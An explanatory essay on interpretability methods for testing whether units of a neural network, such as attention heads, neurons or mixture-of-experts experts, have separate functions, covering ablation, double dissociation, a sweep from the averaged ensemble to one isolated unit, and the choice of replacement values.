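# Testing whether parts of a neural network have separate functions by moving from the averaged ensemble to one isolated unit

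## What it means for part of a network to have its own function

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Training on examples sets the numbers, called weights, that those calculations use. Most large networks contain many near-identical parts that work side by side and pool their results. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks produce their outputs, often want to know whether each part has its own function. One way to test this is to start with the pooled output of all the parts, increase one part's share step by step until only that part contributes, and see which abilities the network keeps.

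The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is one example. It processes its input through a series of layers, many of which contain several attention heads. Each head scores how relevant each word of the text is to the current word, then passes on a mixture of information drawn mostly from the high-scoring words. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, studied a translation model with sixteen heads per attention layer. Each of these layers adds the outputs of its heads together, and the next part of the model receives only the sum. We can't tell from the sum alone whether the heads have different functions or all do the same thing.

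Michel and colleagues silenced heads one at a time in the part of the model that reads the source sentence. Only 8 of the 96 heads there made a statistically significant difference to translation quality, and silencing 4 of those 8 improved the translations. Most heads may have been dispensable individually because they all do the same job, or because they do different jobs, most of which the test sentences rarely required. Counting the heads a network can spare therefore doesn't show whether they have separate functions.

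### Units, ensembles and ablation

A unit, or module, is the part of the network under test. It may be an attention head or something much smaller, such as a group of neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function and outputs one number, its activation. A unit may also be an expert, a larger block in mixture-of-experts models, where a small component called a router selects which experts process each token (a word or piece of a word). *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) examines OLMoE, a model whose router picks 8 of the 64 experts in a layer for each token, so the other 56 are idle for that token even before a researcher intervenes.

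An ensemble is all the units of one kind working together, with their outputs summed or averaged. An isolated unit is one left working while all the others of its kind are silenced. Researchers silence a unit by ablation, which means replacing its output with a value meant to carry no relevant information, most simply zero. They then measure the damage using the network's accuracy, its loss (the measure of prediction error that training tries to lower) or its logits (the raw scores it gives each possible answer before turning them into probabilities).

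The removal effect is the performance lost when one unit is silenced and the rest keep running, and the isolation effect is the performance gained when one unit is switched on and the rest stay silent. Moving gradually from the ensemble to the isolated unit connects these two measurements through a mixing weight α, which runs from 0 for the averaged ensemble to 1 for the unit alone. Researchers have established practices for removing units, for keeping only one, and for comparing the damage across tasks. The combined procedure has no standard name or agreed protocol, so two laboratories could run reasonable versions of it and get results that can't be compared.

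### Active, needed, sufficient

"This head does grammar" can mean that the head is active during grammatical tasks, that it is necessary for them, or that it can do them alone. Each claim requires different evidence, and none implies the others.

Activity is the easiest kind of evidence to observe and the weakest. It is also hard to measure well, because an activation varies with everything else in the input. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, points out that neurons may differ both in their usual activation, near 0 for one and near 3 for another, and in how much they vary, by tenths or by tens. A rise of 0.5 can therefore be large for one neuron and negligible for another, so Wilam expresses each neuron's response in units of its own spread on ordinary input. Even a well-measured response shows only a correlation with the task. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), reviewing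 what interpretability can borrow from neuroscience, make the same point about brain areas that become active during deception, since researchers still dispute whether those areas cause it.

An experiment in *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) showed that a neuron's average impact score across inputs was a poor guide to whether the target task depended on it. The experiment switched off 28 neurons, about 0.006% of the model's total. Performance barely changed when these were the neurons with the highest average scores, or when they were picked at random. It fell by 17.8% when they were the neurons whose scores differed most between examples of the target task and random text.

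A unit can also be sufficient for a function, or nearly so, without being needed for it. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to look at two labelled images, then a third, and return the label of the image that matched the third. Eight heads in its second layer could contribute. The strongest head reached 98% accuracy on its own, but removing any one of the eight lowered accuracy by at most about 1%, because the other seven could cover for it. Singh and colleagues warn that, because of such redundancy, experimenters who only knock units out may wrongly conclude that a unit does not perform a function.

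The opposite case is synergy, where a function needs several units working together. In the translation model, Michel and colleagues found that keeping only the best head in one layer lowered the score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by 13.56 points from its normal 36.05. A removal test on such a layer could show real damage and lead a researcher to credit one head with a function that several heads perform together.

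"Sufficient" has a second meaning that is easily confused with this one. Experimenters sometimes replace a unit's output on one input with its output on another and check whether the network's answer changes to match. As He and colleagues note, if it does, changing the unit is sufficient to change the behaviour, but this does not show whether the unit is necessary. It also does not show whether the unit could do the task in isolation, since everything downstream was still running during the swap.

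None of these tests alone can show that a unit has a separable function. The unit must do a job largely without the other units, and removing it must leave other jobs largely intact. Testing the first condition requires isolating the unit, and testing the second requires removing it and measuring performance on a range of other jobs.

### Double dissociation

Long before anyone ablated an attention head, neurologists used brain damage to test whether two functions are separate. Suppose damage to brain region A harms job 1 and spares job 2. This is a single dissociation, but job 1 may just be harder, so that damage anywhere would harm it first. Now suppose a different patient, with damage to region B, loses job 2 and keeps job 1. Difficulty cannot explain both patients, since job 1 would have to be both harder and easier than job 2. Together, the two results are a double dissociation, which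 He and colleagues rate as stronger evidence that the two functions are separate.

A double dissociation does not prove that two regions have separate functions. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, cite earlier work showing that single-lesion experiments, including double dissociations, can mislead about causes. One reason is redundancy. If regions A and B can each do some third job, damaging only one of them leaves that job intact, so the experimenter credits it to neither region.

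Researchers can run the experiment thousands of times on artificial networks. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six language models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks from four domains. For each task, they estimated which 0.1% of neurons mattered most, replaced those neurons' activations with values from an altered version of the problem, and measured the accuracy lost on every other task, for 2,070 pairs in all. Losses averaged 25.9% when the two tasks shared a domain and 2.5% when they did not.

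| Neurons ablated | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% | 44.3 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% | 10.6 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% | 3.9 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% | 4.0 |

The neurons were always tested on a task that was not used to select them, so the pattern is not just an artifact of selection. The separation is a matter of degree, though. Ablating the physical-reasoning neurons lowered performance in other domains by 4.1%, more than half the drop in social reasoning caused by ablating the social-reasoning neurons. The experiment supports the claim that language tasks need these neurons far more than other tasks do. Because it only removes neurons, it does not test whether these neurons could handle language with the others silenced.

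### Selectivity and the size-matched null

The ratio column measures selectivity, which is how much more an ablation harms a unit's supposed job than other jobs. The ratio doesn't show how large the damage was. Physical and social reasoning both have ratios of about 4, yet the first ablation did twice the damage of the second. Ratios also become unstable when the damage elsewhere is close to zero. If ablating the language neurons had done 0.2 points more damage to other domains, their ratio would have fallen from 44.3 to about 31. It is safer to report both losses alongside the ratio.

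Selectivity can also decrease as more units are ablated. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) ablated each of a model's 448 heads in turn to find those behind a shortcut based on names in the input. The effect was spread across many heads, with the top ten accounting for only 29% of the summed positive effect and the top twenty for 44%. Removing most of the effect therefore requires ablating many heads, but ablating the top 80 reduced accuracy with the original names to 41.9%, so those heads evidently did more than process names.

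Any large enough ablation does some harm, so a raw loss means little without a comparison. In a size-matched null, the experimenter ablates many random sets of units, matched to the chosen set in number and kind, and checks whether the chosen set does more damage. The number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be. With 19 random sets, the strongest possible result is that the chosen set ranks first out of 20, which has a one-in-twenty chance of happening if the choice were meaningless; with 99 sets, that chance falls to one in a hundred. The random units should arguably also come from the same layers as the chosen ones, since silencing all of a layer's heads in *Deneb-Vritra* mattered in some layers and hardly at all in others.

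*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) silenced neurons tied to particular classes of sound in an audio model and, for comparison, an equal number of random neurons. On a music-genre test, silencing the random neurons had no effect. Silencing the targeted neurons changed the results and improved them for country and pop, apparently because the network had been relying too heavily on those neurons. A unit can thus have an effect well beyond the random baseline and still hurt performance on some tasks.

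A part may also matter more than the parts it is compared with, but only slightly. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared heads thought to help with ambiguous words against baseline heads in two language models. The target heads clearly mattered more in the model with 14 million parameters. In the model with 410 million, the difference was systematic but very small, and it disappeared in the layer that handled the task best.

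### Separate modules without separate functions

Engineers can also design a network with distinct modules and few connections between them. Béna and Goodman found that this structural separation did not in general guarantee functional specialization, which they tested in a network small enough to control completely.

Their network had two modules of 25 neurons each. Neurons within a module were densely connected and fed back into one another over several time steps, but only a fraction p of the possible connections between modules existed. In the main experiment, each module received an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to return one of the two digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if one was odd and one even. The modules could divide the work by each recognizing its own digit and sending the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd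 or even.

They measured structural separation with a standard quantity, Q, which compares the connections inside modules with what random wiring would produce. In the preprint, Béna and Goodman (2024) derive it for this network. With n neurons per module there are 2n²(1 + p) connections in total, and random wiring would link any two neurons with probability (1 + p)/2. Inside a module every link exists, so each of the 2n² internal pairs exceeds expectation by 1 − (1 + p)/2. Dividing the total excess by the number of connections gives

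Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)).

Q is 0 when the modules are fully connected to each other and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as the connections between them vanish.

Measuring function was harder, and they used three methods. Probing freezes the trained network and trains a new classifier to read one digit from one module's activity. Ablation trains a single readout on both modules, then masks one module and records which digit suffers. Correlation asks whether a module's activity stays more alike than usual across inputs that share one digit. Each method yields a score for module m and digit k, which they rescale so that 0 means no relationship (10% accuracy, for probing) and 1 a perfect one. A module's specialization is its score for the first digit minus its score for the second. The network's specialization is half the absolute difference between the two modules' values:

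F = |F⁰ − F¹| / 2.

Suppose a probe on one module reads the first digit with 91% accuracy and the second with 37%. The rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.3, so the module's value is 0.6. If the other module's value is −0.6, F is 0.6. If both modules encode the same digit better by the same amount, F is 0, however large that amount is.

On all three measures, specialization was weak even at Q above 0.4, a level usually considered very modular, and it rose sharply only as Q neared its maximum. The formula helps explain this. Q passes 0.4 once p drops below one ninth, which for these modules still leaves about 69 of 625 possible connections in each direction, on a task that needs one bit. An earlier version of the study, Béna and Goodman's *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, used modules of 100 neurons and partly different measures. In that version, two of the three measures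 began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49.

The modules divided the work most clearly when connections were sparsest, but that was also when they were least able to combine their results. The preprint reports accuracy of only about 60% over ten training runs at that sparsity, while a network that read both digits but guessed which to return would score about 50%.

Limiting resources, by using fewer neurons per module or fewer connections between modules, encouraged specialization. Separate inputs also helped. Specialization disappeared when the two digits tended to be the same, because each digit already revealed much about the other. These findings come from a toy network, and Béna and Goodman acknowledge that larger systems may behave differently and that Q may not be the best measure of structure. Their measures also missed at least one plausible kind of specialization. When each module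 had its own output, one module often ended up making all the decisions while the other supplied context.

Specialization also changed within a single run. In networks with many connections between modules, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate. When the digits appeared at random moments, a module whose own digit had not yet arrived began to specialize on the other module's digit. Averaging an ablation score over a whole run would hide that change of role.

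## Moving the weight from the average to one unit

Take N units of the same kind and write uⱼ for the output of unit j on some input. The path from the averaged ensemble to unit i is

output(α) = (1 − α) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N)/N + α × uᵢ.

Unit i, the unit under test, has a share of α + (1 − α)/N of the output and each other unit has (1 − α)/N, so the shares always add up to one. With four units and α = 0.5, unit i has 62.5% of the output and the other three have 12.5% each. Changing α changes only these shares, and the network's learned weights stay fixed.

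A full test has five steps.

1. Choose the tasks. They should include the job each unit supposedly does and several it supposedly doesn't do, with test examples that played no part in picking the units.
2. Record the intact network's score on every task, because the plain average at α = 0 may behave differently from the network as trained.
3. For each unit, run the network at a series of values of α, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
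4. Plot one curve per task for each unit, with the error or loss on the vertical axis.
5. Compare each unit's curves with those of the other units and with a size-matched null.

For a layer with 16 heads and eleven values of α, this takes 161 runs per task, because all the sweeps share a starting point that only has to be run once. A single head ranking first is weak evidence against the null, since in a layer of eight heads, a given head would rank first by chance one time in eight. A researcher would need several tasks, or several separately trained copies of the network, to conclude much from one head's curves.

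### Published relatives of the sweep

No one appears to have published an experiment with this exact sweep, though published work covers its endpoints and some similar paths. The steps above and the curves below are derived from simple assumptions.

*A Mixture of h-1 Heads is Better than h Heads* (Peng, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) has the closest test of the two endpoints. It takes a translation model with eight heads per attention layer and rewrites each layer as an equal mixture of eight "experts". Each expert is the sum of seven of the heads, scaled up by 8/7 to make up for the missing one. The model scored 26.6 BLEU with all the experts averaged and 25.8 with one randomly chosen expert in each layer.

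The units in this apparent move from α = 0 to α = 1 are experts that each use seven of the eight heads. Moving all the weight to one expert lowers one head's weight from 1 to 0 and raises each of the others from 1 to 8/7. The loss of 0.8 points therefore measures the effect of removing one head per layer, and is little evidence of what a head can do alone. Training had also prepared the model for this removal, since each training step used one random expert and ignored the rest.

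In another version, Peng and colleagues trained a gate, a small network that sets the experts' shares separately for each input. This version scored 27.1, and keeping only the expert with the largest share lowered the score to 26.8. The gate's shares had stayed close to equal. Their average entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread, was 1.91, and eight equal shares would give 2.08. If the gate had favoured one expert and split the remainder equally, an entropy of 1.91 would correspond to α of about 0.26, with roughly 35% of the output coming from the favoured expert. Keeping only one expert sets α to 1, which is well outside the model's usual range.

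Some studies have forced a mixture-of-experts model to use a single expert. *Bridging Multimodal Fusion and Expert Routing via Spectral Reliability Descriptors* (2026) did this with an object detector that has three task experts, because how often a router picks an expert doesn't prove the expert is specialized. The expert meant for damaged inputs did best on blurred, noisy, misaligned and missing data, but the normal router still beat every forced choice by 0.3 to 0.7 points on a standard detection score. A shared expert also stayed on throughout, so no task expert was strictly isolated. *Sparsely-gated Mixture-of-Expert Layers for CNN Interpretability* (2022) gave one expert in an image classifier all the weight and examined which classes of image it handled. The correlation between an expert's accuracy on a class and the weight it normally received for that class ranged from 0.58 to 0.89.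 *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) describes a model that is designed to blend all its experts during training and use only the top-scoring one afterwards.

Sweeping a router's temperature gives intermediate points between averaging the experts and using only one. A router turns its scores for the experts into shares, and the temperature sets how strongly it favours high scores. At a very low temperature the top expert has nearly everything, and at a very high one the shares are almost equal. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) measures how far the output of such a soft router is from that of an all-or-nothing router, using synthetic models in which the correct router is known. In *MoEs Are Stronger than You Think* (2025), temperature controls how randomly a language model samples its experts.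 Accuracy rose with temperature, peaked and then fell, and the best setting differed between tasks. But a temperature sweep favours whichever expert scores highest on each input, so it can't produce a curve for any particular expert.

This difference also affects where an α sweep starts. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes global averaging, which uses the same shares for every input, from localized averaging, where a router changes the shares with the input. If each expert outputs a constant, any global average of them is also constant, but a router with enough of these experts can approximate any continuous function. The α path is a global average at every point, so on a model like this it would produce only constant outputs, and the model would already have lost all of its ability at α = 0. This is why the intact network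 is measured separately in step 2.

### Copies, noisy copies and specialists

The curves are easiest to work out when units don't interact, meaning that no unit's output depends on another's and the network's output is a mixture of the units' outputs. If all N units are identical, every mixture of them is the same, so every curve is flat. Any unit, when isolated, does every job as well as the ensemble.

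Now give each copy its own random error, independent of the others, with mean zero and variance σ². When independent errors are mixed, the variance of the result is σ² times the sum of the squared shares. One unit has the share α + (1 − α)/N and the other N − 1 have (1 − α)/N each, which simplifies to

expected squared error = σ²[(1 − α²)/N + α²].

With four units and σ² = 1, the error rises from 0.25 at α = 0 to 0.44 at α = 0.5 and 1 at α = 1. At α = 0.5, the mixture is as accurate as a plain average of about 2.3 copies. The isolated unit has four times the ensemble's error even though all four units have the same function, because the units' errors cancel less as weight moves to one of them. A worse score in isolation is therefore not evidence of specialization.

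In an example with four specialists, each outputs 1 on its own task and 0 on the other three, and the correct output is always 1. The mixture's output on any task is therefore the weight of that task's specialist, which is α + (1 − α)/4 for unit i and (1 − α)/4 for each of the others.

| α | Noisy copies, any task | Specialist, own task | Specialist, another unit's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
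| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The specialist's curves move apart, which is the evidence for separate functions. The gap between the two tasks grows from 0 to 0.63 to 1, while the noisy copies have no gap. A single score pooled over all four tasks would hide this difference, because the specialists' score would rise steadily from 0.56 to 0.61 to 0.75, much like the noisy copies' score.

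A gap can also open because one task is harder. Suppose the noisy copies have an error variance of 1 on task A and 4 on task B. Isolating any copy raises the error from 0.25 to 1 on A and from 1 to 4 on B, so the gap grows from 0.75 to 3 without any specialization. This case is recognizable because every unit produces the same gap in the same direction. With real specialists, as in a double dissociation, the task still performed well depends on which unit has the weight.

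### Splitting the error into competence and disagreement

The noisy copies did worse in isolation even though no copy was any worse than the rest. An identity from Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, makes it possible to measure how much of a loss has this cause. They studied committees of whole networks that each predict a number and whose predictions are averaged with positive weights adding up to one. They called the spread of the members around the committee's output its ambiguity. Under squared loss,

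ensemble error = weighted mean of the members' errors − ambiguity.

A member's distance from the committee is vⱼ − V = (vⱼ − y) − (V − y), where y is the correct answer, V is the committee's output and vⱼ is the member's output. Squaring this and taking the weighted mean over the members gives three terms. The first is the mean individual error. The second is −2(V − y)², because the weighted mean of vⱼ − y is V − y when the weights add up to one. The third is (V − y)², which is the ensemble error. The ambiguity is therefore the mean individual error minus the ensemble error, which rearranges to the formula above.

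The shares on the averaged path always add up to one, so the identity holds at every α. For the noisy copies, the mean individual error stays at 1 while the ambiguity falls from 0.75 to 0.56 to 0, so the entire increase in error comes from lost disagreement. For a specialist on its own task, the mean individual error falls from 0.75 to 0.38 to 0 as the weight moves away from the three units that can't do the task. Reporting these two quantities next to each curve shows whether isolation changed the competence of the units in use or only removed the benefit of averaging them.

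Krogh and Vedelsby point out that a million identical networks hold no more information than one of them. They also note that measuring ambiguity requires only the members' outputs, so a researcher can estimate it on all the unlabelled data available. Current work still splits performance in a similar way. In *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* (2026), a training signal that rewarded experts for complementing each other made an ensemble of routers more diverse on all four tasks. The performance of individual routers stayed about the same on three tasks and improved on the fourth.

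The identity also predicts the shape of the curve. Treat the plain average as one member with weight 1 − α and unit i as the other with weight α. Let E(0) and E(1) be the errors at the two ends, and let D be the mean squared difference between unit i's output and the average. Then

E(α) = (1 − α)E(0) + αE(1) − α(1 − α)D.

For the noisy copies, D is 0.75, so at α = 0.5 the formula gives 0.125 + 0.5 − 0.1875 ≈ 0.44, which matches the table. If the loss is squared error and nothing transforms the mixture afterward, three numbers from the endpoints determine the whole curve, and the intermediate runs add no information. In a real network, the intermediate runs show where the curve departs from this parabola. A departure means that later layers are transforming the mixture.

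The parabola has its lowest point strictly between the ends when E(0) and E(1) differ by less than D. In that case, giving unit i more than an equal share of the weight reduces the error, but the other units still help. Krogh and Vedelsby looked for the best weights for a whole ensemble and found that some members should get zero weight, either because they predict badly or because their outputs are too similar to those of the other members.

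Language models choose among words instead of predicting a number, and for them the split needs a different loss. Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019), in *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*, give a version for networks whose logits are averaged before conversion into probabilities. This is the same as taking the geometric mean of the members' probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one. Write p for the true distribution of answers, qⱼ for a member's prediction, q̄ for the ensemble's, and D(p ‖ q) for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly q approximates p. Then

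D(p ‖ q̄) = mean of D(p ‖ qⱼ) − mean of D(q̄ ‖ qⱼ).

This result is stated for equal weights, but the algebra also works for unequal weights that add up to one, so it covers an α sweep over logits. It doesn't apply unchanged to plain accuracy, which is a good reason to record the loss as well.

Experiments by Webb and colleagues also suggest that isolated units will often do badly because of how they were trained. The experiments varied whether the members of an ensemble learned to reduce their own errors, the ensemble's error, or a blend of the two. When only the ensemble's error counted, small networks became accurate together but poor individually. In an ensemble of 256 tiny networks trained this way to classify pictures of clothing, dropping random members quickly ruined accuracy. An ensemble of independently trained members tolerated the same losses, though many members were redundant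 and the full ensemble was less accurate. A blend with 99% of the weight on the ensemble's error matched the accuracy of training on that error alone, and kept it with more than half the members missing.

The heads of an ordinary transformer train jointly, with no loss of their own, so a collapse at α = 1 should be expected by default. It may show only that a head relies on others to correct its mistakes. With large image classifiers, Webb and colleagues found that fully joint training instead produced one member that performed well by itself, while all the others performed poorly. In an α sweep, that member would keep every ability and the rest would lose them all. The units would not have separate functions, even though some of the individual curves would look impressive.

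### Averaging and adding give different answers

So far the ensemble has been an average. The heads in a transformer layer are added together, and for them the natural path leaves unit i alone and turns the others down:

summed output(α) = uᵢ + (1 − α) × (the sum of the other units).

This path starts from the layer as trained and ends with one unit at its normal strength. The two paths can lead to opposite conclusions about the same units.

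Suppose three units each receive a different clue to a yes-or-no question. The odds are even before any clue, and each clue favours "yes" by 100 to 1. If the clues are independent given the answer, their odds multiply, so together they favour "yes" by 1,000,000 to 1. A network can do this by addition, because multiplying odds is equivalent to adding their logarithms, called log-odds. Averaging the three log-odds instead would give odds of only 100 to 1.

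On the averaged path, the odds are 100 to 1 at every α, so isolating a unit looks harmless. On the summed path, the odds start at 1,000,000 to 1, fall to 10,000 to 1 at α = 0.5, and reach 100 to 1 for the isolated unit. The chance of being wrong therefore rises from about one in a million to about one in a hundred.

These figures measure confidence on inputs where all three clues agree, and accuracy behaves differently. The averaged and summed ensembles always give the same answer, because dividing the total log-odds by three never changes its sign. If each unit is right 100 times in 101 and the units' errors are independent, both ensembles are right about 99.97% of the time, while one unit is right about 99.0% of the time. An experimenter who measured only confidence along the averaged path on these inputs would miss this loss of accuracy.

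Adding log-odds is also a simple model of how some networks work. In this model, a network consists of parallel circuits. Each circuit computes one feature of the input and makes a prediction from it, and the network adds these predictions as logits. In an image classifier, one circuit might predict an animal's species from its nose while another predicts it from its ears. Small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, appear to run several such calculations at different frequencies and add the results.

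If this model is right, removing a circuit multiplies the error. When each circuit has 100 to 1 odds of being right, going from three circuits to two raises the error rate on inputs where the circuits agree from about one in a million to one in ten thousand. A test with a few hundred questions would probably miss this hundredfold increase. Removing a circuit that has memorized particular answers instead removes those answers and leaves the others intact. Real networks seem to contain both kinds of circuit, so you can't tell from a small drop in accuracy which kind a unit is.

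The parallel-circuits model is an idealization that depends on strong conditions. Each circuit must be well calibrated, meaning that it is right 99% of the time when its output implies 99% confidence. The clues must also be independent given the answer. If three units all use the same clue, the true odds are still 100 to 1, and adding up their outputs overstates the odds by a factor of 10,000. On inputs where all three units agree, the summed path gives the same curve for redundant units as for independent ones, falling from 1,000,000 to 1 down to 100 to 1. The experimenter therefore has to measure disagreement across many inputs to distinguish the two cases. The three independent units would disagree on about 3% of questions, while identical units would never disagree. The model also fails if one circuit uses another's output, or if features combine in more complicated ways than addition.

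### How later layers bend the curve

The original transformer adds the output of each attention layer to the signal from earlier layers, then uses layer normalization to shift and rescale the result to a standard size. Liu, Liu and Han (2021) argue in *Multi-head or Single-head?* that this makes the sum of the heads act much like an average. The choice between averaging and adding might therefore seem to matter little in a transformer.

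For an α sweep, averaging the heads is not similar enough to summing them to treat the two as equivalent. Normalization would cancel the difference in scale if it acted only on the heads' total, but it also acts on the incoming signal. Suppose eight heads each add a vector of length 1 in the same direction, and the incoming signal has length 8 at right angles to them. Adding the heads' sum turns the signal by 45 degrees, while adding their average turns it by only about 7 degrees. Normalization changes the length of the combined signal but not its direction (leaving aside the learned adjustments it also applies), so later layers receive quite different information in the two cases. The "ensemble" at α = 0 on the averaged path is therefore a network whose heads contribute at one eighth of their trained strength.

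Multiplying the whole averaged path by N repairs the starting point, but it amplifies the isolated unit N times by the end. The paths differ in how strongly they run each unit, compared with the trained network:

| Path | Strength of unit i | Strength of each other unit |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged | α + (1 − α)/N | (1 − α)/N |
| Averaged, then multiplied by N | 1 + (N − 1)α | 1 − α |
| Summed | 1 | 1 − α |
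| Gradual removal of unit i | 1 − α | 1 |

With the four specialists, unit i seemed to improve at its own task on the averaged path as the others faded, with its error falling from 0.56 to 0. The apparent improvement came from averaging, which had reduced the specialist's correct answer to a quarter of its size. On the summed path, the error on that task stays at 0, while the error on another unit's task rises from 0 to 0.25 to 1. The gap between the tasks appears on both paths, but only the summed path starts from the intact network's behavior, so it is the better choice for units that the trained network adds together.

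Nonlinear steps later in the network can distort either path. Suppose a later neuron outputs zero for any input below 0.5 and passes on only the excess above it. On the averaged path, the specialist's output on its own task starts at 0.25 and reaches 0.5 at α = 1/3. The neuron outputs nothing before that point, so the ability seems to appear suddenly. On another unit's task, the output never exceeds 0.25, so that curve is flat. On the summed path, the signal for the specialist's own task gets through at every α, while the signal for the other task fades to zero at α = 0.5. Each kink occurs where the mixture crosses the neuron's threshold and isn't evidence of a change in the units themselves.

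Measuring accuracy adds its own threshold, because each answer is either right or wrong. With the three clue-reading units, the other two can outvote unit i only while their combined weight is greater than its weight. This stops being true at α = 0.25 on the averaged path and at α = 0.5 on the summed path. On both paths, accuracy stays at 99.97% until that point and then drops in a single step to 99.0%.

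Deleting units one at a time avoids half-strength outputs, which may never have occurred in training. It also gives different curves. If an experimenter deletes noisy copies in turn and averages the survivors, the error rises from 0.25 to 0.33, 0.5 and 1. The first deletion adds only 0.08, so any one copy looks nearly dispensable, although isolating it adds 0.75. With specialists, the order of deletion matters. Deleting irrelevant units lowers the error on a task from 0.56 to 0.44 to 0.25, and deleting the unit responsible for the task raises it to 1. With eight units, there are 5,040 orders in which to delete the other seven. The α path needs no order because it turns them all down together, but only deletion shows which of them was doing the task that was lost.

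## What replaces the silenced units

The α path fades every unit but one to zero. Zero is still a value, though, and a researcher could choose a different one. Write rⱼ for the value that replaces unit j's output uⱼ(x) on input x. The summed path then becomes

summed output(α) = uᵢ(x) + the sum over all other units j of [(1 − α) × uⱼ(x) + α × rⱼ].

The replacement values have no effect at α = 0, but at α = 1 they make up everything the layer outputs apart from uᵢ(x). Isolating one head in a layer of 16 means choosing 15 replacement values, and that choice can determine whether the head appears able to do a task.

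### Four replacement rules

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call an ablation total if the replacement value does not depend on the input. Four rules for choosing the value meet this condition. E stands for the average over a chosen set of inputs.

- Zero ablation: rⱼ = 0.
- Mean ablation: rⱼ = E[uⱼ(X)], the unit's average output.
- Resample ablation: rⱼ = uⱼ(x′), the unit's output on another input x′ drawn at random.
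- Optimal ablation: rⱼ = the constant a that minimizes E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]. Here M(X) is the intact network's prediction, M(X, a) is its prediction with the unit fixed at a, and L measures how far apart they are.

A popular fifth rule, counterfactual ablation, replaces the unit's output with its output on a matched input, such as the same sentence with different names. This is only a partial ablation, because the matched input still carries information about the original.

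The rules can give different results even for a single unit. Suppose a unit outputs 0 on three quarters of inputs and 4 on the rest, so its mean is 1. A later neuron computes 1 minus the unit's output and replaces any negative result with zero. In the intact network, the later neuron outputs 1 on three quarters of inputs and 0 on the rest.

| Replacement | Value of the unit | Later neuron's output | Mean squared error against the intact network |
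|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Mean | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Resample | 0 or 4 | 1 or 0 (average 0.75) | 0.375 |
| Optimal | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |

The average activation produces an output of 0, while sampled activations produce an average output of 0.75. In terms of the later neuron's function f, f(E[u]) differs from E[f(u)]. For a linear f, the two would be equal, and Li and Janson show that the mean would also be the best constant under squared error. In this nonlinear example, the mean is the worst of the four rules. Resampling has twice the error of the optimal constant because it compares two independent draws of the neuron's output, and their difference has twice the variance of either draw.

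### Objections to zero and the mean

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests an explanation of a network by resampling activations in ways that should preserve the network's behaviour if the explanation is right. The paper's appendix gives three reasons for replacing activations with sampled values rather than with zero or the mean.

A fixed value can put the network in a state it never reaches on real inputs. The appendix illustrates this with a module whose activations are points on a plane, and marks their mean and the zero point. Neither has to lie near real activations. If the activations formed a ring, for example, their mean would be at the empty centre, and training would have done nothing to make later layers respond sensibly to it.

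Another problem with mean ablation is that the measured damage can depend on errors the network was already making. For example, fixing a module at its mean might happen to raise a network's numerical predictions, even though the module is irrelevant to the test data. Mean ablation would then make the module look useful if the network's predictions on those data were already too high, and harmful if they were too low.

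The last objection is that fixed values remove variation the network may depend on. The appendix describes a hypothetical network with three modules, M1, M2 and M3, trained with dropout, which silences random parts during training. The network normally uses M1 and M2, but when M2 is silent it uses M3 instead and performs almost as well. Setting M2 to zero therefore makes it look irrelevant. Resampling M2 gives the network misleading values, which it continues to use, so performance drops. *Causal scrubbing* acknowledges that the example is somewhat unrealistic. Both measurements are correct, since the network normally uses M2 but can perform almost as well without it. The resampled result is more informative for a researcher who wants to know what M2 normally does.

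Despite these objections, recent studies use fixed values. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used zero ablation for its main experiments and repeated the experiments with means, acknowledging that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) used means to check its circuits, the subsets of parts and connections that supposedly carry out a task. In early results, this check was much harder to pass when sampled values replaced the parts outside the circuits.

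### What resampling inserts

A sampled activation is realistic, but it comes from a different input. Li and Janson distinguish deletion, which removes information about the current input, from spoofing, which supplies false information about it. Suppose a network must tell two equally likely inputs apart, and all the relevant information passes through one component. Deleting that information should make the network give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Inserting the component's output from the other input makes the network give the wrong answer a probability of 1, so the loss is infinite. Only the loss from deletion measures how much the missing information contributed.

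Spoofing is especially troublesome when a researcher isolates a unit. In the example of the three clue-reading units, with "yes" and "no" equally common, the isolated unit is right 99.0% of the time, as before, when the other two are set to zero. Mean ablation gives the same figure because each silenced unit's positive and negative log-odds average to zero.

If the other two units are given the outputs they produced on a different, randomly chosen question, they nearly always agree with each other and outvote the isolated unit. The network then in effect answers the other question, and accuracy falls to about 51%. If each silenced unit instead takes its output from its own random question, the two cancel out half the time, and accuracy is about 75%. Accuracy changes even though the isolated unit does exactly the same thing in every case.

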